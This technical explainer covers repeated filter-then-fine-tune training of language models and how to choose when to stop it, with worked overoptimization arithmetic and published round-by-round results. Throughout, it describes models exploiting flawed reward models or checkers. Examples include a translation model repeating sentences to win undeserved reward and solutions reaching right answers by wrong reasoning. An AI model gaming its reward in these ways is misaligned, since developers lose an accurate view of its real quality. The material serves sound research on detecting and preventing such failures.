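# Early stopping on held-out reward in repeated filter-then-fine-tune training

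## What is repeated filtering and fine-tuning, and what does it mean to stop it early?

Repeated filter-then-fine-tune training improves a language model using its own answers. Developers sample several answers to each of many prompts, score them automatically, discard the low-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on the rest, meaning they continue its training on that small, selected set. The improved model then answers the prompts again, and the cycle repeats. A single cycle is commonly called rejection sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, Lambert ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

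The score used for filtering is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want, so the model's true quality tends to rise for some rounds and then stall or fall, even while the score keeps rising. Early stopping means using a measurement that wasn't used for filtering to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep.

### One round with small numbers

Suppose developers sample 8 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the current model. A scorer then assigns a number to each of the 8,000 answers. The scorer may be a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. The scores fill a table with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and the developers choose which cells to keep.

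Keeping the best answer in every row yields 1,000 training examples, one per prompt. Keeping the 1,000 highest-scoring answers overall yields the same number but spreads them unevenly, because easy prompts supply several examples and hard prompts may supply none. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the two rules differ by one example. The overall rule drops the fifth prompt's best answer, which scored 0.6, and keeps a second answer to the third prompt, which scored 0.7. A threshold also favors easy prompts. If 30 percent of the 8,000 answers clear it, 2,400 survive, and some prompts may contribute eight examples while others contribute none. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, limited the imbalance by keeping at most 10 of the 32 or 64 solutions they sampled per problem.

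Fine-tuning then raises the probability of each word fragment in the kept answers, using the same loss function as for human-written examples. Rejected answers have no direct effect. The updated model generates the answers for the next round, and developers usually save a copy of it, called a checkpoint, before that round begins.

Selection for high scores compounds from round to round. Suppose, as an idealization, that the fine-tuned model copies its training set perfectly, so that one answer from it is equivalent to the best of 8 from the old model. (Drawing n answers and keeping the highest scorer is called best-of-n sampling. Developers also use it on its own when a model is answering prompts, without changing the model.) On average, the best of 8 scores higher than 8/9 of the answers the old model would give to the same prompt. The second round takes the best of 8 from a model whose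 every answer is already a best of 8, which is equivalent to the best of 64 from the original model, and the third round is equivalent to the best of 512.

The usual measure of how far this has moved the model is the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the new model than under the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 nats after one idealized round, 3.2 after two and 5.2 after three. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples copies them only roughly, so real figures will differ, but pressure on the score accumulates even though each filter looks as mild as the last. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare training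 methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does.

If the filter used a fixed threshold and fine-tuning copied the surviving answers perfectly, every answer in the second round would already pass and the filter would remove nothing. This is one reason to raise the threshold as training goes on. A pass-or-fail checker has no threshold to raise, so later rounds help only because fine-tuning copied the answers imperfectly the first time and because the improved model now solves some prompts it used to fail.

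### Four published versions of the loop

The earliest of these methods was expert iteration, introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017). It used a slow tree search to find good moves in the board game Hex, trained a fast network from scratch to imitate them, and then used the network to guide the next search. The search produced the training examples, as sampling and filtering do for language models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept only written-out reasoning that ended in the correct answer, some of it produced with that answer as a hint, and fine-tuned the original model afresh each round. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) filtered translations with a learned reward model, raised the threshold in steps, to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and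 continued training from the latest model. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, instead checked outputs against known answers for mathematics and test cases for code, and restarted from the base model each round, as STaR did.

*AdaSTaR* (2025) calls these two practices "resetting" and "accumulating". Zelikman and colleagues reset to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues reset to limit drift from the base model, and found that this preserved performance on related tasks better than accumulating did. Resetting is only partial, because the weights return to the start but the training examples still come from the latest model, so whatever the filter favored in earlier rounds carries over through the data.

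### Training reward, gold reward and held-out reward

The training reward is the score used to filter the answers, and the rounds optimize it directly. The gold reward is the quality the developers want, such as the considered judgment of the people who will use the model. Measuring that with human judges after every round is expensive, so experimenters often use a large reward model instead. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized only against the smaller ones. They could then use the larger model to measure how "true" quality changed, at least within the experiment.

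A held-out reward is a score that developers keep out of both filtering and fine-tuning and use only to judge checkpoints. Developers can create one by splitting a set of human preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half, as in a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that Lambert reproduces. The stopping signal is the measurement used to end the rounds or pick the checkpoint. In several of the published methods, this signal is something weaker than a held-out reward as defined here.

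### Overfitting and overoptimization

A model overfits when it does well on the prompts it trained on but worse on new prompts, by the same measure. In overoptimization, the training reward keeps rising, even on new prompts, while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes the two by the metric, which is the same for training and new prompts in overfitting but "was never quite right" in overoptimization. Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting can be treated as a special case of a target becoming unreliable when optimized, where the target is the score on a finite set of samples. Lambert's distinction is more useful for deciding when to stop, because testing on new prompts reveals overfitting, while detecting overoptimization requires a different scorer.

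Some arithmetic makes this plain. Put both rewards on one scale. The distance between the score developers see during training and the quality they get in use then splits into two parts:

(training reward on training prompts − training reward on new prompts) + (training reward on new prompts − gold reward on new prompts)

The first bracket is the overfitting gap. Growth in the second bracket, once the gold reward has begun to fall, is overoptimization. Here are invented figures for two successive rounds:

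| Measurement | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, training prompts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Training reward, new prompts | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gold reward, new prompts | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The overfitting gap is 0.02 in both rounds, but the second bracket has grown from 0.08 to 0.18, and the model has become worse. Anyone watching only the first two rows would conclude that training is going well and run a fifth round.

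Scoring new prompts with the same reward model cannot reveal this, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on them. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes scored a translation higher when they repeated the sentence, regardless of the translation's quality. A translation model that learns to repeat itself will also do so on unseen sentences and get the same undeserved reward. They nevertheless continued training for as long as the same reward model's scores improved on a separate set of source sentences. That check catches memorization, but it missed the other problem, since the reward kept rising with further rounds of sampling while human ratings favored stopping after the first.

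An answer checker reduces the second bracket but doesn't eliminate it. Its reward is close to the gold reward if the developers care only about final answers. If they also want sound reasoning, the checker falls short because it passes solutions that reach the right number by a wrong argument. Singh and colleagues saw substantially more of these solutions when they gave the model the answer as a hint. Evaluating on held-out problems with the same checker would count all of them as successes.

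### Ending the rounds and choosing a checkpoint

"Early stopping" involves deciding when to end the rounds and which checkpoint to keep, which may be one from several rounds earlier. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* gives the textbook recipe for ordinary neural networks, which is to stop as soon as the error on a validation set (examples kept out of training) is higher than at the previous check, and go back to the weights from that check. Under this recipe, the checkpoint kept is always the one just before the stop. But real error curves rise and fall repeatedly. Prechelt shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and its lowest point was at epoch 205. He therefore records the time of the stop and the time of the minimum separately. A criterion determines when to halt, and the result of the run is whichever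 weights had the lowest validation error up to then.

Software also separates the decision of when to stop from the decision of which model to keep. In Keras, a widely used neural-network library, the *EarlyStopping* routine has one setting for patience, which is how long training may continue without improvement, and another for whether to restore the best weights. The second is off by default, so when training stops early, a user who has set only the patience gets the last model instead of the earlier, best one.

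Suppose the held-out reward over six rounds is 0.58, 0.63, 0.61, 0.64, 0.62, 0.60. A developer who stops at the first decline stops after round 3 and goes back to the round 2 checkpoint, which scored 0.63. A developer who waits for two declines in a row stops after round 6. If this second developer goes back to the best checkpoint, they keep round 4, at 0.64. If they don't go back, they keep round 6, at 0.60, which is worse than the first developer's result and took twice the computation. Stopping late wastes some rounds but can be fixed by going back, whereas a developer who stops after round 3 never trains the round 4 checkpoint. This favors waiting, but waiting has a drawback too, because every extra round adds another candidate to the list from which the developer picks the highest score.

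Published methods combine the decisions of when to halt and which checkpoint to pick, sometimes both between rounds and within them. Zelikman and colleagues ran their rounds on one benchmark until performance leveled off, then reported the best results. Gulcehre and colleagues also picked within each fine-tuning step, training for 500,000 updates and keeping the checkpoint with the best reward-model score. The discussion below concerns choices between rounds, where the candidates are usually one checkpoint per round. Careful developers also set aside a final test set, which they use once, after choosing the checkpoint, to estimate how good it is.

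The stopping signal can fail in two ways. First, the held-out reward may share some of the training reward's errors. A model that exploits those errors scores better on both, so the signal to stop comes late or never. Second, the held-out reward is measured on a limited number of prompts and answers, so luck affects each checkpoint's score. The checkpoint with the highest score is the most likely to have been lucky, so its score overstates what it would get on fresh data.

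## How does true quality change as rounds accumulate against one reward model?

Early stopping helps only if further training eventually makes the model worse. The standard evidence that this happens comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured how gold reward changes as selection against a fixed reward model grows stronger. Under some assumptions, their curve also describes how gold reward should change over repeated filter-then-fine-tune rounds, which they did not run.

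### The founding experiment

The experiment began with GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model scored 100,000 pairs of their answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and tested their predictions on the other 10,000. They then optimized against each small reward model using either best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the language model's weights in many small steps to raise the score. They set the starting model's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward so that a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

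One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a reward model with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a training reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, with a training reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a training reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward can vary this erratically on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly, peaks and then falls while the training reward keeps climbing.

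### Two curves and where they peak

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the fitted curves use its square root, d. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting model, they are:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization improves true quality, and β determines how much that rate falls as distance grows.

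The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β), the peak's position, as the maximum score.) For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). Because α/β is in the exponent, small improvements in the reward model can move the RL peak a long way. If α/β is 3, cutting β by a tenth moves the peak about 40 percent further out.

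The curves also show how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong point. If training ends at x times the peak distance, the model keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − x)² of the peak gain under the best-of-n curve and x(1 − log x) under the RL curve. At 1.5 times the peak distance, 75 percent of the gain remains under best-of-n and 89 percent under RL. At twice the peak distance, none remains under best-of-n and 61 percent remains under RL.

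Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it cannot be right there, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. When they plotted gold reward against training reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

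### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

True quality can keep rising even when the training reward is an imperfect measure of it. Suppose the training reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high training reward then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each additional point of training reward brings half a point of gold reward. The training reward overstates the improvement, but the improvement never stops, so a developer in this situation should keep running rounds.

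Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and selection eventually reaches answers so long that more length no longer helps. On this interpretation, α already includes the loss to noise, and β, the only term that gives a reason to stop, mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar answers.

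### What moves the peak

Larger reward models have a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward climbs higher before it starts to fall. β decreases smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the RL runs, α was nearly the same for every reward model, so increasing the reward model's size mostly made it harder to exploit.

More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less consistent. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. With 2,000 comparisons, the average prediction loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

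Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule for how the amount of data affects gold reward. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about a quarter. Their theory also implies that the KL a developer can allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

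Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between training reward and gold reward was nearly identical. This suggests, from only two sizes, that when to stop depends more on the reward model than on the language model.

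### Why the real decline may be worse

In this experiment the gold reward is the output of a 6-billion-parameter neural network, and the small reward models learned from its labels. If the gold model overrates some kind of answer, the small models tend to learn the same preference, and the result counts as genuine quality in the experiment. On the riddle, for example, the gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", only 0.48.

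For this reason, the ICML version of the paper describes the method as giving only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues add that the underestimate probably worsens as the small reward model approaches the size of the gold one. This casts some doubt on the encouraging results for larger reward models, which may seem robust partly because they share more of the gold model's mistakes. Quality as judged by humans probably peaks lower, and perhaps sooner, than these curves suggest.

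### Other methods and other shapes

Quality also rises and then falls in direct preference training, which fits the language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on a summarization task, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Quality rose and then fell with KL under all three. In the runs allowed to move furthest from the starting model, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The RL formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so data of this kind support the rise and fall more firmly than they support an exact equation for it.

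A more recent case uses rubrics, which are checklists a grader applies to each answer. In the medical experiment of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 of RL training and had declined by step 600. The training score kept rising after the peak, reaching 72 percent.

True quality often rises and then falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that as best-of-n selection grows stronger, gold reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how gold reward varies along the training reward's ranking. For example, if quality improves up to the 95th percentile of that ranking and declines above it, mild selection helps but strong selection hurts.

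Their theorem that there is never more than one turning point is too broad. It holds if gold reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. In one counterexample, gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 1 percent, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward is then 0.31 for a single answer, 0.42 for the best of 3, 0.18 for the best of 15 and 0.63 for the best of 100. Someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the second rise. Real averages over many prompts have looked much smoother, so a single peak is a reasonable working assumption, though the support for it is empirical.

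### From one curve to eight rounds

To apply the best-of-n curve to repeated rounds, we need to know the total selection across them. As shown in the first section, three rounds of best-of-8 equal the best of 512, and the general rule takes a few lines to derive.

If fine-tuning copies the selected answers perfectly, t rounds of best-of-n with the same reward model equal one round of best-of-n^t from the starting model. For a given prompt, if one answer from the starting model has probability u of scoring at or below some training reward, the best of n answers has probability uⁿ, because all n must score at or below it. The next round begins with a model whose single answers have probability uⁿ, so taking the best of n again raises uⁿ to the power n. After t rounds the exponent is n^t. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to train a model toward very strong selection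 while drawing only a few answers at a time.

Putting n^t into the usual formula for the KL of best-of-n gives

KL after t rounds = t log n − 1 + n^(−t)

The last term soon becomes negligible, and each further round adds log n nats.

With the purely illustrative values n = 4, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and has a height of 1.

| Round | Equivalent to the best of | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
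|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 8.70 | 2.95 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 3.18 | 0.65 |

Nearly two thirds of the gain in true quality comes in the first round, and almost all of it has come by the third. Stopping one round before the peak loses less than 1 percent of the peak gain, stopping one round after it loses about 4 percent, and stopping four rounds after it loses a third. A developer therefore needs a signal that shows the decline well before round 8, but it doesn't have to be precise enough to tell round 3 from round 4.

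The training reward won't show this decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues found that the training reward grows roughly in proportion to d, at least once optimization is well under way. If so, it would rise by about half between rounds 4 and 8, while the model lost a third of its real improvement. By round 13 the model would be worse than the one the developer started with, although no one has tested the curve that far. Round 8, at about 10 nats, is close to the limit of the tested range.

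The number of answers per prompt determines how finely a developer can choose when to stop. With these constants, the ideal amount of selection is roughly the best of 150. With n = 2, training reaches it after about seven rounds, which leaves many usable checkpoints on either side. With n = 64, the total gain is 0.99 after the first round and 0.88 after the second, so a developer who first checks after two rounds has already passed the peak. A better reward model delays the peak. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and, with n = 4, would arrive after about 12 rounds instead of between the third and the fourth.

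### What the calculation assumes

The largest idealization is the assumption that the model learns to copy its best-of-n answers perfectly. Sessa and colleagues tested several ways of training a summarization model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers, as in filter-then-fine-tune training, raised the training reward noticeably less than methods that also penalized the model for producing poor answers. A real round of best-of-4 probably raises the reward less than perfect copying would, which would delay the peak in true quality.

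Their results support the idea that small steps compound. A model trained repeatedly toward the best of 2 or 4 answers from its own recent version showed essentially the same trade-off between training reward and KL as models trained directly toward the best of 4, 8 or 16. But this comparison used training reward, so it leaves open whether the gold reward is also the same after many small steps as after one large one, as the table assumes.

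Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without any benefit. In RL, where each step starts from the result of the last, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew by equal amounts. In the table, the increase in d shrinks from 0.80 in the first round to 0.23 in the eighth. If d instead grew by 0.80 every round, the same curve would give total gains of 0.64, 0.96, 0.96, 0.65 and 0.01 after rounds one to five, so almost all the improvement would be gone by the fifth. Real rounds may lie between these cases, so the overall pattern in the table is more credible than the exact round at which each value appears.

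The KL formula is also only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because selection can at most make the model always give the better one. The formula is reliable when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. After eight rounds of best-of-4, the equivalent of n² is about 4 billion, so the guarantee covers only prompts where even the most likely answer has a probability far below one in 4 billion. This may hold for long essays but not for short factual answers.

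This error hardly affects the gains in the table, because Gao and colleagues computed d from the same formula when they fitted their curve. In both the curve and the table, d is in effect a relabeling of n. The error matters when someone measures a model's actual KL and looks up that value on the curve.

Compounding also depends on the filter. The calculation applies to keeping the best of n answers to each prompt. A fixed threshold would not compound in this way, but giving high-scoring answers more weight without discarding the rest does. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that when each round begins from the last round's model, the tilt toward high reward accumulates relative to the original model.

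### Replacing the reward model between rounds

So far the reward model has stayed frozen. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate what this should achieve in RL. They divide a total distance d into k equal stretches, each with a new reward model. One stretch earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them earn

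R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain is larger by βd log k with new reward models than with a frozen one. None of this difference comes from α, so new reward models don't recover what is lost to random noise. They help because the latest answers now resemble the reward model's training data.

The estimate assumes that α and β are the same for each new reward model and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, the peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high, so ten new reward models would bring ten times the best possible gain from one. This result is suspiciously good, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k, which they leave to later research.

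In the best-of-4 example, eight rounds would bring a total gain of about 5.1 if new comparisons let each round gain as much as the first. With the frozen reward model, they bring 0.65. Splitting the training into more rounds doesn't account for any of the difference, since many small rounds against one reward model are equivalent to a single large one. In practice, new reward models help much less than the 5.1 figure suggests, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still reports some overoptimization after four iterations.

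## What has happened to models after several rounds?

The eight-round calculation in the previous section assumed that only flaws in the reward model can make a model worse. Real experiments don't isolate that cause. They usually run for two to five rounds, and most filter with an answer checker, which leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does. Even so, models tend to gain a lot in the first round and less in each later one, and some end up worse than a round or two earlier.

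### The first results, from 2023

Gulcehre and colleagues tracked their reward model's score on unseen sentences while training translation models with a method called ReST. On a German-to-English dataset, a model trained only on human translations scored 70.9 out of 100. Fine-tuning it on its own unfiltered samples raised the score to 71.9, and four further steps with a rising filtering threshold raised it to 77.8. A second round of sampling, with three more filtering steps, raised it to 83.1. On an English-to-Chinese dataset, the second round added only 0.8 points. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to those of the model trained only on human translations, but that comparison can't show whether quality rose at every step, as the score did.

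The score was also approaching its maximum. Gulcehre and colleagues drew 200 translations per sentence from a model that had been through three filtering steps and kept the highest-scoring one. The selected translations reached the maximum possible reward, above the human translations in the dataset. They may have been better than the human translations, or the selection may have favored outputs that the reward model mistakenly scored too high, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

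Singh and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a check of the final answer. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round. On unseen MATH problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the larger model scored 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third. On unseen APPS problems, accuracy fell in the second round, as it did on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

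They also checked whether the later rounds on MATH helped merely by adding data. Sampling three times as many solutions from the original model and training on them once gave 40.3 percent, less than two or three rounds did, so sampling from an improved model seems to help somewhat. But the margins are small, and the 0.9-point difference between the second and third rounds could be random variation between training runs. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, which they attributed to such variation, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

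### Three rounds, and then five

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. The researchers reran STaR and ReST-EM on three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were MedQA, which has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems. Each model first learned from about 1,000 worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then trained on its own correct solutions to several thousand other questions, restarting from the base model every round. STaR sampled one solution per question, while ReST-EM sampled ten and kept all the correct ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, and includes HSIR, the paper's new method.

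| Method and task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, MedQA | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| ReST-EM, MedQA | 49.9 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| HSIR, MedQA | 49.9 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| STaR, GSM8K | 75.0 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| ReST-EM, GSM8K | 75.0 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| HSIR, GSM8K | 75.0 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 85.0 |

When scores clearly improved, more than half of the gain came in the first round. STaR gained nothing on MedQA in three rounds. Small differences on MedQA deserve little weight, because with 1,273 test questions a single model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

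Zhong and colleagues then continued to five rounds on MedQA with the smallest model. Accuracy rose and then declined under both STaR and ReST-EM, while under HSIR it kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. In the three-round results for this model, STaR and ReST-EM were both still improving in round 3 (ReST-EM went from 42.8 to 45.5 percent), so the decline came later and a three-round experiment would have missed it.

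They suspect that the older methods overfit to easy questions. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 80 percent, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10 percent. With 32 samples per problem, an easy problem yields about 26 correct solutions and a hard one about 3, so the hard problems supply only 11 percent of the training data. If training then raises the success rate on easy problems to 95 percent and leaves the rate on hard ones at 10 percent, the hard share drops to under 10 percent in the next round. Keeping at most 10 solutions per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, would have raised it to about 24 percent, still less than half, even though half the problems are hard.

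*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports the same drift in models that handle both images and text. Over five rounds, accuracy rose quickly, then leveled off, and in some runs declined, while the share of hard problems in the training data shrank. Drawing more samples per problem helped in the first round but made almost no difference later.

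HSIR counters the imbalance by reusing failed solutions. It finds incorrect solutions in which the model stated the right answer partway through and then switched to a wrong one, cuts the reasoning off at that point, and has the model answer immediately. It also discards correct solutions with repetitive reasoning. After one round on MedQA with the smallest model, ReST-EM scored 41.6 percent, reusing failed solutions alone 44.5, removing repetition alone 42.7, and the two together 45.3. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from the extra solutions to hard questions.

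This makes the overfitting explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because HSIR changes two things at once, and Zhong and colleagues tested them separately only for a single round. Recycling also uses the answer key in a questionable way. In their example, the model's solution switches between options C and D, and the method cuts it off just after "perhaps the answer is D", which is correct. A solution that goes through all four options will often mention the right one, so some of the recycled solutions are guesses with the doubt removed, though test accuracy still rose.

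Repetitive problems can also harm a model that writes its own problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines R-Zero, a method that trains models this way. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A modified version that penalized repeated problems, including ones that looked new but exercised the same skill, improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. Wrong answers may also have contributed to R-Zero's decline, since it has no outside answer key, but the modification targeted the variety of the problems.

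### Rounds with a proof checker

Formal mathematics offers a much stricter filter. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a proof passes only if every step is valid. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter proving model to the mathematics of optimization. In each round, the model searched for proofs, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the rest. On 400 test problems, two rounds raised the share solved with the smallest search budget from 13.25 to 28.75 percent, and the share solved with 32 times that budget from 32 to 50 percent. Each round helped, but by less than the one before.

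Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the remaining problems, which were harder and needed longer chains of dependent steps. Their model also had far more problems to practice on than the APPS models did, because it searched for proofs of thousands of translated exercises and of theorems throughout Mathlib, Lean's large shared library. This may be why they saw diminishing returns rather than the decline that Singh and colleagues saw in round 2, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

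### Rising accuracy can hide a loss of variety

Accuracy is usually measured with one answer per problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and it can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its accuracy is 30 percent and its pass@8 is 94 percent. After some training, it solves half the problems 90 percent of the time and never solves the others. Its accuracy has risen to 45 percent, but its pass@8 has fallen to 50 percent.

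Accuracy looks good after this round, but the next round has little room to improve the model. The filter can keep only correct solutions, and the model no longer produces any for half the problems. Pass@k is therefore a better guide than accuracy to what later rounds can gain, though accuracy better describes the current checkpoint.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning, and in some cases ordinary fine-tuning, made a model's answers less varied by this measure while improving accuracy. The published filtering experiments are more reassuring, at least for the first few rounds. Singh and colleagues' larger model beat its base model at every k they tried, usually by the most at k = 1. With a majority vote over 64 solutions per problem, it scored 48.8 percent on MATH, compared with 44.0 percent for the base model. Li and colleagues'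 figures also improved at both search budgets. Neither set of results covers the fourth and fifth rounds, where the declines on MedQA and in R-Zero appeared.

### Losses on other tasks

A model can stay accurate on the task it trains on while losing other abilities. Zhong and colleagues tested this with IRPO, a relative of filter-then-fine-tune training that pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and continues from the latest model instead of restarting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K word problems and tested it on both GSM8K and MedQA after each round. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed (91.4, 92.0 and 91.9 percent), so testing on held-out word problems would not have revealed the drop in MedQA accuracy from 52.6 to 48.4 to 41.3 percent.

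The loss was avoidable, since MedQA accuracy stayed near 53.5 percent in all three rounds when Zhong and colleagues selected the training solutions with HSIR and otherwise used the same kind of training. They also tested the MedQA-trained models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The IRPO model scored between 22.5 and 23.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so its small decline there means little.

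Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round and found no major loss on a suite of 23 varied reasoning tasks. Restarting is probably part of the reason, since they also found that it worked better on related tasks than accumulating training across rounds.

Training on correct data can still make a model worse. Before running their own rounds, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model directly on textbook proofs translated into Lean. The model then solved fewer test problems, even though the proof steps were valid. It had picked up the textbooks' style and used up its search budget on steps that Lean accepted but that did not advance the proof. Removing the proofs that were least likely under the original model reduced the harm only slightly. Proofs that the model generates itself are closer to its usual output, which is one argument for training on filtered samples.

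### Decline without any reward

Repeated training on a model's own output can produce a rise and a fall even when there is nothing to exploit. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, proved this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The procedure has no filter and no reward:

1. Fit a model to n examples with noisy labels, using more features, p, than examples.
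2. Draw n new inputs and label them with the current model's predictions.
3. Fit a new model to those predictions, choosing the smallest weights that match them, and repeat from step 2.

When there are fewer examples than features, each new model recovers only part of the previous one and sets the rest to zero. Noise from the original labels is spread over all directions, so each round removes a fixed share of it. In their simplest case, the true signal lies along a single direction in which the inputs vary strongly. Almost any set of inputs captures that direction well, so the signal fades much more slowly than the noise.

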